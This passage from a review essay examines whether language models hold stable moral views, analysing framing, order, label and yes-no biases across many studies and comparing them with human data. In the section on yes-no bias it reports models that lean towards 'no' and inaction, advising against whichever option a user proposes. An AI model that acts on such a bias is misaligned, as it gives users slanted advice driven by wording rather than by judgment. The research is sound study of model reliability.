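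If a model has no stable view, different ways of measuring its stance will disagree even when each gives precise results. Noise around a fixed stance averages out over many answers, so forced choice, rating scales and free text should all settle on the same leaning. A model without one might reliably approve of turning the trolley when it picks a letter and reliably disapprove when it writes a paragraph, and collecting more answers would only make the conflict clearer. This test works only if the questions are equivalent, so answers about "wrong" can't be compared with answers about "forbidden".

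Several of these explanations can be true of one model. It might have a human-like framing effect, a bias towards answering A and some noise, and a researcher could estimate each by changing the frame, swapping the letters and rerunning the prompt. A model that has learned the human pattern may also have no stable view, because a model of many people's judgments may not have a single view. Noise can't fully explain the answers of a model with no stable view, since noise is variation around a fixed leaning. But a model could have a firm stance on killing a patient for organs and none on pulling the switch in the trolley problem.

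### Why answers alone cannot separate values from errors

Suppose a researcher shows that a model's verdicts shift exactly as people's do. The model might have fixed values that the framing distorts, or values that depend on the frame. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result about human behaviour that also applies to this question. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer what people want from what they do. They divided a person into a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The resulting behaviour, or policy, is

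$$p(R) = \pi.$$

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, *π*. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces *π*, because a planner can output *π* whatever the reward function is. Knowing what someone would do in every situation therefore does not limit what that person might value.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours absurd accounts. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function. In one absurd account, the person values nothing and just behaves this way. In another, the person is perfectly rational and values exactly whatever they do. In a third, the person hates everything they do and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. These accounts are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account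 has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Any realistic account also has a mirror image of similar complexity, in which both the values and the planner are reversed. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, rather than prove, that realistic accounts are more complex.

One of their appendices comes close to framing. They add a two-way switch to every situation that can affect only the person's behaviour. They use it to represent manipulation, for example by misleading advertisements, but it could also represent a frame. If behaviour differs between the two settings, the person can't be fully rational with fixed values. But the person may have fixed values and a planner that fails in one setting, or a rational planner and values that change with the switch. Both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour.

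Two explanations fit a model's 72/22 split equally well. The model may have fixed values and a framing bias, or its values may depend on the frame. Even a researcher who assumes fixed values can't tell which frame causes the error. The model might favour the sure option unless the mention of deaths distorts its answer, or favour the gamble unless the mention of lives saved distorts it.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the decision process might help show what a person wants. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Different steps lead to the same action. Looking inside only helps if the observer interprets those steps correctly, which is difficult with a brain and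 may also be difficult with a neural network.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing what other people want. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. Researchers can state such assumptions explicitly and see how much they can infer from them.

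In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) make four assumptions: the frame does not change what people really prefer; people encounter one frame or the other by chance; anyone who would choose the same option in both frames really prefers it; and the frame never pushes people in opposite directions. On these assumptions, half of the population is consistent: the 22% who choose the sure option in either frame and the 28% who always gamble. Of these consistent people, 44% (22/50) prefer the sure option. The other half's preferences can't be inferred from their choices, so the share of the whole population that prefers the sure option could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 0% and 94%.

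Goldin and Reck also point out that mixing two wordings evenly biases the average towards 50%. Here the mixture gives 47%, compared with 44% among consistent people. Calculating a model's stance by averaging over question forms carries the same risk, because cases in which the form decides the answer will look like moral indecision. A researcher can at least ask a model both versions and see which verdicts are consistent, without assuming that all shifts go the same way. The third assumption is harder to avoid, and it fails if the same bias affects the answer in every frame.

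Another approach is to show people both frames and ask what they endorse. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who see their conflicting answers to the disease problem still want to be consistent, but gave no figures. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, doubt that claim. They cite two experiments by Frisch (1993), in which 69% and 47% of people who had shown the framing effect said that both versions should be treated the same. In their own experiment with a slightly modified problem, 71% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame, and about 20% of participants showed the effect individually. Participants then saw both versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. The average was 0.4, or 1.3 among those who had shown the effect. Arguments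 for and against consistency barely changed the ratings. The figures from this experiment cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult comprehension question.

People seem more willing to correct inconsistent choices about money. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 students to make hypothetical retirement investments, showed them pairs of choices that conflicted with standard principles of rational choice, and let them change one, both or neither. Among the 237 who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. These students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they were not simply changing answers whenever asked. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that participants may still have guessed what the experimenters wanted. In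 *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) also found that many people want to follow such principles and revise choices that break them.

The results may differ because an investment described in two stages is easy to misread, while in the disease problem people can reasonably want both to make sure that someone survives and to preserve the chance that everyone does. If so, endorsement can identify some shifts as errors without counting others as errors. It is not a neutral test, though, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values also vary with the order of questions. A model's endorsement is also harder to interpret because it is one more piece of generated text. Human writing often recommends consistency, so a model may recommend it too without applying it to its own verdicts.

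### When the choice of words carries information

A frame can reveal facts as well as the speaker's opinion, which is one reason McKenzie and colleagues argue that some framing effects are not errors. In one experiment, participants had to pour water from a full cup into an empty one. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they tended to hand over the one that had been full. People use "half empty" for something that has lost water, so the phrase contains information about the past that "half full" does not.

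Listeners' inferences from such phrases can produce a framing effect on their own. In a 2017 study by Leong and colleagues, people rated a basketball player as more valuable when told he had "made 40% of shots" than when told he had "missed 60%". A second group estimated how a typical player performs, and those who read "made" tended to give a lower figure. A third group read the player's full record, both made and missed, alongside one of these estimates, and their ratings differed in a similar way even though the record was not framed. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball and had less need to guess what was typical.

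This explanation suits descriptions of a single object better than it suits the disease problem. The disease problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths, so the wording would have to reveal something that favours one programme over the other. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has shown that it does, and they instead explain the choices by incomplete preferences. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 with no exact figure in mind or, like the student in Sartre's example, feel torn between fighting the Nazis and staying to support his mother. If neither option is better by a person's own values, switching between them when the frame changes does not mean that either choice was wrong.

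That defence works better for choices than for moral verdicts. A person with no preference between two programmes can pick either. But Demaree-Cotton's point about contradiction still applies to someone who says that turning the trolley is wrong in one frame and not wrong in the other. A consistent person with incomplete values would say the matter is unsettled, an answer that forced-choice questions usually don't allow.

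Predicting text well involves tracking the speaker's choice of words. If a user asks about a treatment that "cures 80% of patients", the wording may suggest that most treatments do worse. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording, so it doesn't carry this information, but the model may not be able to tell that from the prompt. A model whose answer to a factual question shifts with the wording may therefore be making a sensible inference in the wrong setting. A shift on a moral question is harder to defend, because the wording mostly reflects what the speaker already thinks.

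### Should developers remove human biases?

Many researchers treat human-like biases in models as defects to correct. Dentella and colleagues object that this assumes such biases do people no good and that a model without them would be neutral. They dispute the first assumption by arguing that mental shortcuts often work well in ordinary life. A doctor may describe a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse, and a patient who responds to the description is using a helpful cue. The usefulness of a shortcut also varies between situations and groups of people, so no single list of biases to remove would suit everyone.

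On the second, they give the example of a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction will stay on course, but removing the bias means deciding that the car should turn, which is itself a moral position. Developers face a similar decision with the disease problem. They could make the 72/22 model consistent by training it always to choose the sure option, always to choose the gamble, or to choose each option with the same probability in both frames. All three would be consistent, so developers would need some other reason to pick one, and a model with millions of users would spread their choice.

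This is a good argument against assuming that less bias always means better judgment, but it doesn't show that developers should leave framing effects alone. Doing so is also a decision, and it gives influence to whoever words the question. Dentella and colleagues extend their point about neutrality to biases found only in models, such as the yes-no bias. The case for keeping those is much weaker, since they have no evident use in human life and correcting them doesn't have to favour either side of a moral dispute.

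## Do models show the framing and order effects found in people?

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models and people on four problems modelled on the disease problem. Each puts 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of town equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves all or none. The models received every problem in both gain wording ("200 people are saved for certain") and loss wording ("400 people will die for certain"). Each model answered each version 30 times, each time in a new conversation at temperature 1. The gaps below are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

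| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap | Gap after reading up to four information cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models chose the gamble more often under loss wording than under gain wording, as people do. For every model, the gap is larger than the 24 points that DeKay found among US adults with the usual incomplete wording, and for four models it is larger than Tversky and Kahneman's 50. The models were sampled at temperature 1, so a low temperature can't explain these gaps. But when Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the problems without changing the frame, the gap moved by between 7 and 50 points, depending on the model.

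The human half of the experiment is weaker because the 198 students saw each topic in only one frame, and the two gain problems (outbreak and fund) always came before the two loss problems (storm and wildfire). In decisions made with little or no extra information, students chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 30). Some of that gap may come from tiredness, or from students caring more about lives than about equipment, so Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare its size with the models' gaps.

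Both students and models could read cards about the options before choosing, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. With cards, the models' gaps shrank in 17 of 18 comparisons, but this is weak evidence that information counters framing effects. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they gave a model that had tended to gamble under loss wording a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell to 36 points with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. Students who opened all four cards showed a gap of 6 points, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero or 15.

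### Gambles for money and advice on risky decisions

All six of those models answered without writing out any reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones, giving 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles for money. The conversational models' choices shifted with the order of the options and with whether they were worded as gains or losses. The reasoning models' choices barely shifted, and these models mostly picked the gamble that paid more on average. People were much less sensitive to the frame than the conversational models were.

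The comparison with people may be misleading, because of how Ge and colleagues scored consistency across frames:

$$1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\,p(\text{gain})-\bigl(1-p(\text{loss})\bigr)\right|$$

Here *p* is the rate of choosing a given gamble and *X* is the set of choices. A perfect score requires choosing a gamble as often in the gain version as rejecting it in the loss version. This makes sense if the loss version turns winnings into losses of the same size, but that changes the outcomes, while the disease problem keeps them the same. A respondent who always took the less risky gamble would score zero, and a population that split evenly on every question would score a perfect 1 however much its members switched between versions. The study treated its 360 participants as one population, and their choices were closer to an even split than any model's, so averaging may explain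 part of their apparent consistency.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions about healthcare, money, careers and legal or consumer rights. The gain wording of a prompt might give a 60% chance of a favourable outcome, and the loss wording a 40% chance of not achieving it. The model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Its recommendation changed with the frame in 32.4% of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. About 92% of the changes were from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, or from "yes" to "uncertain", and noise would not run so heavily in one direction. In a smaller test with three models and more conversational prompts, answers differed across frames in 34.3% of comparisons, against 7.1% when the researchers reran the same prompt.

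Loss wording made these models more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it makes people and models gamble. These results are compatible because the prompts present different choices. In the disease problem, both options mention deaths, and the sure loss looks especially bad. In the advice prompts, only the proposed action has a stated chance of failure, so mentioning failure makes that action less attractive.

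The advice changed in 33% of cases for each of two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Ge and colleagues had found Gemini 2.5 Pro insensitive to the frame. Gemini's rate fell to 14% with the conversational prompts, so the size of its framing effect is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in every prompt, changes fell to 6.7%, about the level of noise. This remedy is useful for developers, but its success is unsurprising because it removes most of the difference between the two prompts. The study didn't put the same questions to people, so we can't tell whether they would have been more consistent.

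These studies show that valence framing changes many models' answers, but little of the evidence concerns moral judgment. The gambles are about money, and the advice is mainly about what would be prudent for the person asking. Lives are at stake in only one of Chandramouli and Gernand's four problems, the outbreak, and there the model has to choose a programme, not say which is right.

### Pushing a man and pulling a lever

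Moral psychologists have long distinguished personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, from impersonal harm, such as diverting the trolley from a distance. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 60 scenarios, including both kinds of dilemma, to 30 people and two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both models date from 2022 and are now outdated. People and both models endorsed impersonal sacrifices more often than personal ones. The size of the difference (*d*) was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003.

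The last figure is so large because *d* divides the difference in average answers by their spread, and the newer model's answers hardly varied. Endorsement rates can differ by at most 100 points, so a *d* of 12.11 implies a spread of no more than about 8 points (100/12.11). The model responded to each kind of dilemma much more uniformly than people did, but this does not mean that it drew a moral distinction 18 times as strong. It was also less willing than people to endorse personal sacrifices, contrary to the popular idea that machines reason like utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences.

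The study mainly tested whether 153 other people could tell the models' answers from human ones. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. In personal dilemmas, they agreed with the models' answers more than with the human ones. But across all types of scenario, they were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it.

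Garcia and colleagues call the contrast between personal and impersonal harm a framing effect. This uses the term loosely, because the two cases differ in their facts. In the footbridge case, the man is used as a means of stopping the trolley, while in the lever case, the death of the worker on the side track is only a side effect. Anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect has a reason to judge the cases differently, as does anyone who objects to using physical force on someone. A test of framing would describe the same push in two ways. A model that condemns the push and accepts the lever may therefore be consistent, and the comparison can show only whether it draws the distinction where people do.

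Newer models still distinguish between diverting the trolley and pushing the man, some of them more sharply than people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 65% of participants accepted diverting the trolley and 27% accepted pushing the man. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put both cases to four OpenAI models, 100 times for each wording. When the prompt described the case in full and asked "Should I...?", the models approved of diverting the trolley in 94% to 100% of answers. The two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never approved of pushing the man, while the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini approved in 43% and 71% of answers. The gap between the two cases was 100 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 51 for o3 and 29 for o3-mini. It was 38 points for the human participants, who answered on a rating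 scale.

The form of the question sometimes affected the answer as much as the case did. GPT-4o-mini never answered yes when asked "Should I push?" after a full description, but it said that pushing was morally permissible in 92% of answers. These answers need not contradict each other, since someone can think an act is permissible and still advise against it. The same model also said yes to the trolley question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which suggests that it also has a yes-no bias.

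### The order of evidence

Human jurors tend to give more weight to what they heard last. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to repeat an experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025). In the original experiment, 120 lawyers and lay people in Poland read simplified versions of six real criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. Participants rated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Some gave a single rating at the end, while others also gave one after the first passage. The models received English translations of the cases. Each model completed 720 trials, with no memory between trials.

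| Respondent | Ratings requested | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Final only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Interim and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Interim and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Interim and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

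GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both rated the defendant guiltier when the evidence of guilt came last. On average, this effect was about as large in GPT-4o as in people, and roughly a third as large in GPT-5.2. But giving an interim rating affected GPT-4o and people differently. In people, it strengthened the influence of the most recent evidence, lowering the final rating when the evidence of innocence came last and raising it when the evidence of guilt did. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders.

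Bessis and colleagues also told the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their ratings. GPT-4o's order effect remained significant under every instruction, and only telling it to reason carefully clearly reduced the effect, by about 0.3 points. Whether a defendant committed a crime is a question of fact, so these are errors in weighing evidence rather than shifts in moral view, though they would still matter morally if a court relied on the ratings.

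### The order of cases and of answer options

In people, the clearest order effect in moral judgment comes from the order of whole cases. People judge the switch case more harshly if they have just condemned pushing the man. Researchers have done very little to test this in models, and most start a new conversation for every question to prevent it. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in moral dilemmas, notes that people judge a bad deed less severely after a worse one, but it did not investigate whether models would shift if dilemmas came in a sequence. *TPvG* (2026) sets out a framework that moves from single moral decisions to sequences with feedback. This is a step toward testing order effects, but reacting to feedback is different from judging the same two cases in the opposite order.

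A proper test would present the switch and footbridge cases in one conversation, in both orders, and check whether order changes the verdict on the switch case more than the verdict on the footbridge case. It would also need a version in which the model reads the first case without judging it. Otherwise the model's first answer becomes part of the text from which it predicts the second, and it may just be matching its earlier answer.

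An older experiment suggests that the order of answer options can affect a model's later moral answers. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave text-davinci-003 a set of surveys from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. One survey asked for the respondent's politics and then for the moral considerations that mattered most. When the political options were listed from liberal to conservative, the model described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of about 1,000 runs. When the list was reversed, it described itself as strongly liberal in 99.3%, so it was almost always choosing the last option. Its later moral answers moved slightly towards those of people with the politics it had declared, though even the "liberal" runs remained fairly close to human conservatives.

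No human sample behaves like this, and it would be wrong to describe either answer as the model's politics. But the same model called pushing the man impermissible in 100% of runs with one order of answers and more than 99% with the other. Park and colleagues found nine questions that the model answered almost the same way every time, and its answers to three of them flipped when the options were reversed. Giving nearly the same answer in every run is therefore weak evidence of a firm view unless the answer also stays the same when the options are reordered.

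Option order still affects later models. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose the first-listed answer to opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. GPT-3.5 had preferred the last of seven options, so a correction cannot assume the same direction of bias in every model. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models to compare each pair of wrongs in both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. According to that paper, it is unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than people.

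### Stories that do not move the decision

Chun and Elkins (2026), by contrast, found in *The Paradox of Robustness* that sad stories had almost no influence on models' decisions when explicit rules governed them. They tested eight models on nine cases involving loans, university grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. The prompt also contained either a vivid account of the applicant's hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length, on a subject such as a botanical garden.

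Across 14,618 responses to these two kinds of prompt, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Verdicts differed in 2.9% of matched pairs, with almost as many changes in the applicant's favour as against. When the researchers changed the decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700, the models gave the correct new decision 82% of the time, so they were not just repeating a fixed answer. In a separate test, seven of the eight models followed a one-line instruction to approve the application regardless.

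The result also did not depend on telling the models to ignore the story. Without that instruction, the shift was +1.0 points. When Chun and Elkins also deleted the rules that made personal stories inadmissible and placed the story among the facts of the case, the shift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. In an extension to immigration cases, the shift was small but statistically detectable, at +0.8 points.

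The paper describes the effect as roughly 100 times smaller than in people, which goes further than the evidence allows. It uses Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The models' *h* was 0.003, which the paper compares with human values of 0.3 to 0.8. An *h* of 0.3 is roughly the difference between 50% and 65%. But the human figures come from other tasks, such as the disease problem and mock trials in which jurors had to disregard inadmissible evidence, and nobody gave people these nine cases. A loan officer who only has to notice that 672 is less than 680 might also ignore the story. Chun and Elkins call a human study on identical scenarios the most important next step.

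### Does the type of task explain the difference?

Framing should matter less when the correct answer is clearer. A story has little influence on a loan decision when the rule sets a clear threshold, because a bias that would sway an undecided model hardly affects one that is already 99% likely to deny the loan. In the outbreak problem, both options save 200 people on average and no rule determines which to choose, so framing should have more effect.

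Some of the evidence fits this account. Chun and Elkins tested three cases in which the rules gave no definite answer. The average shift was only +2.3 points, but it reached +8.2 in a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". The interval for that case runs from −1.5 to +17.9, which includes zero, so the evidence is weak. Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant passages shifted models' verdicts on short moral scenarios, even though the passages were as irrelevant to the question as the hardship stories were to the credit score. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that emotional wording also shifted people's judgments of open moral dilemmas, and suggests that models give such cues less weight than people do and give explicit practical justifications more.

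The same account may explain why reasoning models are steady on gambles. Ge and colleagues compared every choice with that of an ideal player who maximises the average payoff, and one option in each gamble always had the highest average. A model that does the arithmetic therefore has a rule to follow, much like the lender's. In the disease problem the averages are equal, so the arithmetic doesn't favour either option. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, so their results don't show whether such models would be equally steady there.

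Task type can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also changed different things. Zhang and colleagues, like Chandramouli and Gernand, reworded the facts on which the decision depended, while Chun and Elkins left those facts alone and added a story. A model might easily ignore an irrelevant story but still react to whether an applicant "meets five of the six requirements" or "fails one of the six". To separate the two explanations, a study would have to test the same models on reworded decisive facts under a strict rule and on open moral dilemmas with added hardship stories. For now, the narrative result is good evidence about emotional appeals in rule-bound decisions but weak evidence about framing in general.

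### Have the models met these problems before?

A model that recognises the disease problem or a trolley case may repeat the published result. It could also avoid the effect because it has learned that the two descriptions are equivalent. Either way, its answer would be weak evidence of how it handles a new case.

A model that recognises a dilemma may also decline to take a side. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had come to recognise the trolley dilemma reliably and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice. Himmelreich found something similar with GPT-4o. When asked only "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", the model answered yes 14% of the time and mostly gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the situation without naming it, the model answered yes every time. An experimenter who used only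 the named version might have concluded that GPT-4o was reluctant to sacrifice one person for five. The 14% figure was also unstable, since the model had answered yes to the same prompt 30% of the time nine days earlier.

Memory of the disease problem probably doesn't explain all of the framing effect. Before reading any cards, every model in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed a large gap between the gain and loss wordings, and this didn't depend on which wording the outbreak and the fund had. But all four problems share the disease problem's structure of 600 units, a third of them safe, so a model could recognise the pattern under a new story. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed almost no gap except on the outbreak. They chose the safe option in at least 97% of runs on every other version, but in only 73% and 66% when the outbreak's safe option read "400 people will die for certain".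 The models may have been recalling the textbook case or responding to the mention of deaths, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Researchers can reduce the risk by changing the details. Chun and Elkins replaced familiar cut-offs with odd ones, such as a minimum credit score of 723, and the three models they tested still made the correct decisions regardless of the stories. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. Numbers are easier to change in a loan decision than in a moral dilemma, where the familiar part is usually the story.

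Familiar wording can also make a model look more consistent than it should. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios from published experiments by altering a word or two. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94, where negative numbers mean immoral, and doing so "to shave him" at +0.48. GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. When the person shut out of a lift became an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, the human rating rose from −2.36 to +1.22, and the model's only from −3.47 to −3.28. But the model's rating rose by more than people's when copying a classmate's exam answers became copying notes about the exam. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to similar strings of words and not to similar meanings. These mixed results don't establish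 that for all models, but they show why a low flip rate is not enough evidence of consistent judgment. A model that responds mainly to familiar wording will pass a test of paraphrases, so the test also needs some changes that ought to alter the verdict.

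## Why do models answer no to a question and to its reverse?

A model that answers no to a question should answer yes to its reverse. Suppose someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. They could ask a chatbot whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on the call rather than help. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this example to describe research at University College London, in which models tended to say no to both kinds of question, and so advised against whichever option the user asked about.

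Two biases can make a model answer no when asked about leaving. Omission bias favours staying because staying changes nothing, so a model with this bias answers no about leaving and yes about staying. A yes-no bias towards "no" makes it answer no to both questions. An experimenter who asks only about leaving can't tell which bias caused the answer.

### The experiments with people and four models

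Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested people and models for both biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all now several generations old. The prompts asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would.

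In Study 1, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 cases. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to Dolan, this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Simply following rules would therefore not explain the preference for inaction, as it could in a case like pushing a man off a footbridge, where acting breaks a rule.

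In Study 2, which included 474 people for comparison, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes required a yes and sometimes a no. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also leaned towards "no", whichever decision that meant. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception. Both biases appeared again in Study 3, which used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit and included 491 people for comparison.

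People were also inconsistent, but less so than the models. 404 Media reports that in the Reddit cases, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the yes and no versions, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The most consistent model was about twice as sensitive to the wording as people were, and the least consistent was about seven times as sensitive.

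The omission bias was also large in questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate but that helps many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Study 1 had found the models more altruistic than people, but this pattern suggests that such a finding depends heavily on whether the altruistic option in the chosen cases requires action.

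Cheung and colleagues attribute both biases to post-training. But their comparison of yes and no versions does not show why the models tended to answer "no". The cause could have been the word itself, its place in the prompt, or a general tendency to reject whatever the question proposed.

### Labels that reverse a model's apparent values

The label on an option can influence a model's answer as much as the word "no". The Moral Machine is an experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. An earlier study by Takemoto turned its scenarios into prompts for language models, each with a "Case 1" and a "Case 2". Takemoto used the choices to estimate how much a model favoured, for example, the young over the old or pedestrians over passengers.

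Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated this with 50,000 scenarios and Llama 2 7B chat, a small model from 2023, and got almost identical results. The model seemed to favour men over women, passengers over pedestrians, and people who crossed illegally over people who obeyed the law. But when Oh and Demberg changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the nine estimated preferences reversed.

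With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. When Oh and Demberg kept the old labels but put "Case 2" first, it strongly preferred whichever scenario was labeled "Case 1". A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the dataset is unbalanced, as Oh and Demberg found Takemoto's was. Suppose the second option spares the man in 60% of the scenarios that set a man against a woman. A model that always picks the second option will spare the man 60% of the time and seem to value men more, while one that always picks the first will seem to value women more. A new label that shifts the model from one position to the other can therefore reverse many apparent values at once.

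Oh and Demberg rebuilt the dataset so that each feature appeared equally often under each label. Some models then had no significant preference on several dimensions, and small changes to the prompt still altered the preferences of every model they tested. In many of the invalid answers, Llama 2 wrote that it could not choose because both cases involved deaths. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but the standard analysis discards such answers and estimates the model's values from the rest.

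The models were much steadier when one option was clearly right. Their accuracy on such cases stayed high across the different prompts.

### Adding the word "not"

Elkins and Chun tested 16 models by adding "not" to a proposal. In one of their 14 dilemmas, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads either that he should rob the store or that he should not, and has to reply "agree" or "disagree". Elkins and Chun collected 30 answers to each version.

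If a model always has to pick one answer and treats the two proposals as opposites, its rates of agreement with them should add up to 1. Elkins and Chun therefore calculate

$$p_0 + p_1 - 1$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the rate of agreement with "should" and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate with "should not". Four small models, which anyone can download, agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time. Their score was −0.54, which means that they mostly disagreed with both. Commercial models scored −0.08 if American and +0.16 if Chinese.

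The American average is almost perfect because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the robbery, the American models agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" only 2% of the time, for a score of −0.58. On the medical dilemmas, commercial models as a group agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time, for a score of +0.34.

These models probably didn't think the man should commit robbery. In the hand-coded sample, 13% of responses gave reasons that contradicted the decision, and among the small models 32% did. The required format put the decision before the reasons, and the prompt didn't specify what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with. A model that replies "disagree" to "he should not rob the store" and then argues against robbery has probably applied "disagree" to the robbery instead of the sentence. Its moral view may be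 consistent, but software that records only the decision will record the opposite view.

Elkins and Chun misread one of their results. In a case about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians, the small models scored 100% for endorsing the shot under both wordings. Under the scoring rule Elkins and Chun used, this means the models agreed that he should fire and disagreed that he should not, which is consistent. Elkins and Chun instead say that these models ignored the "not".

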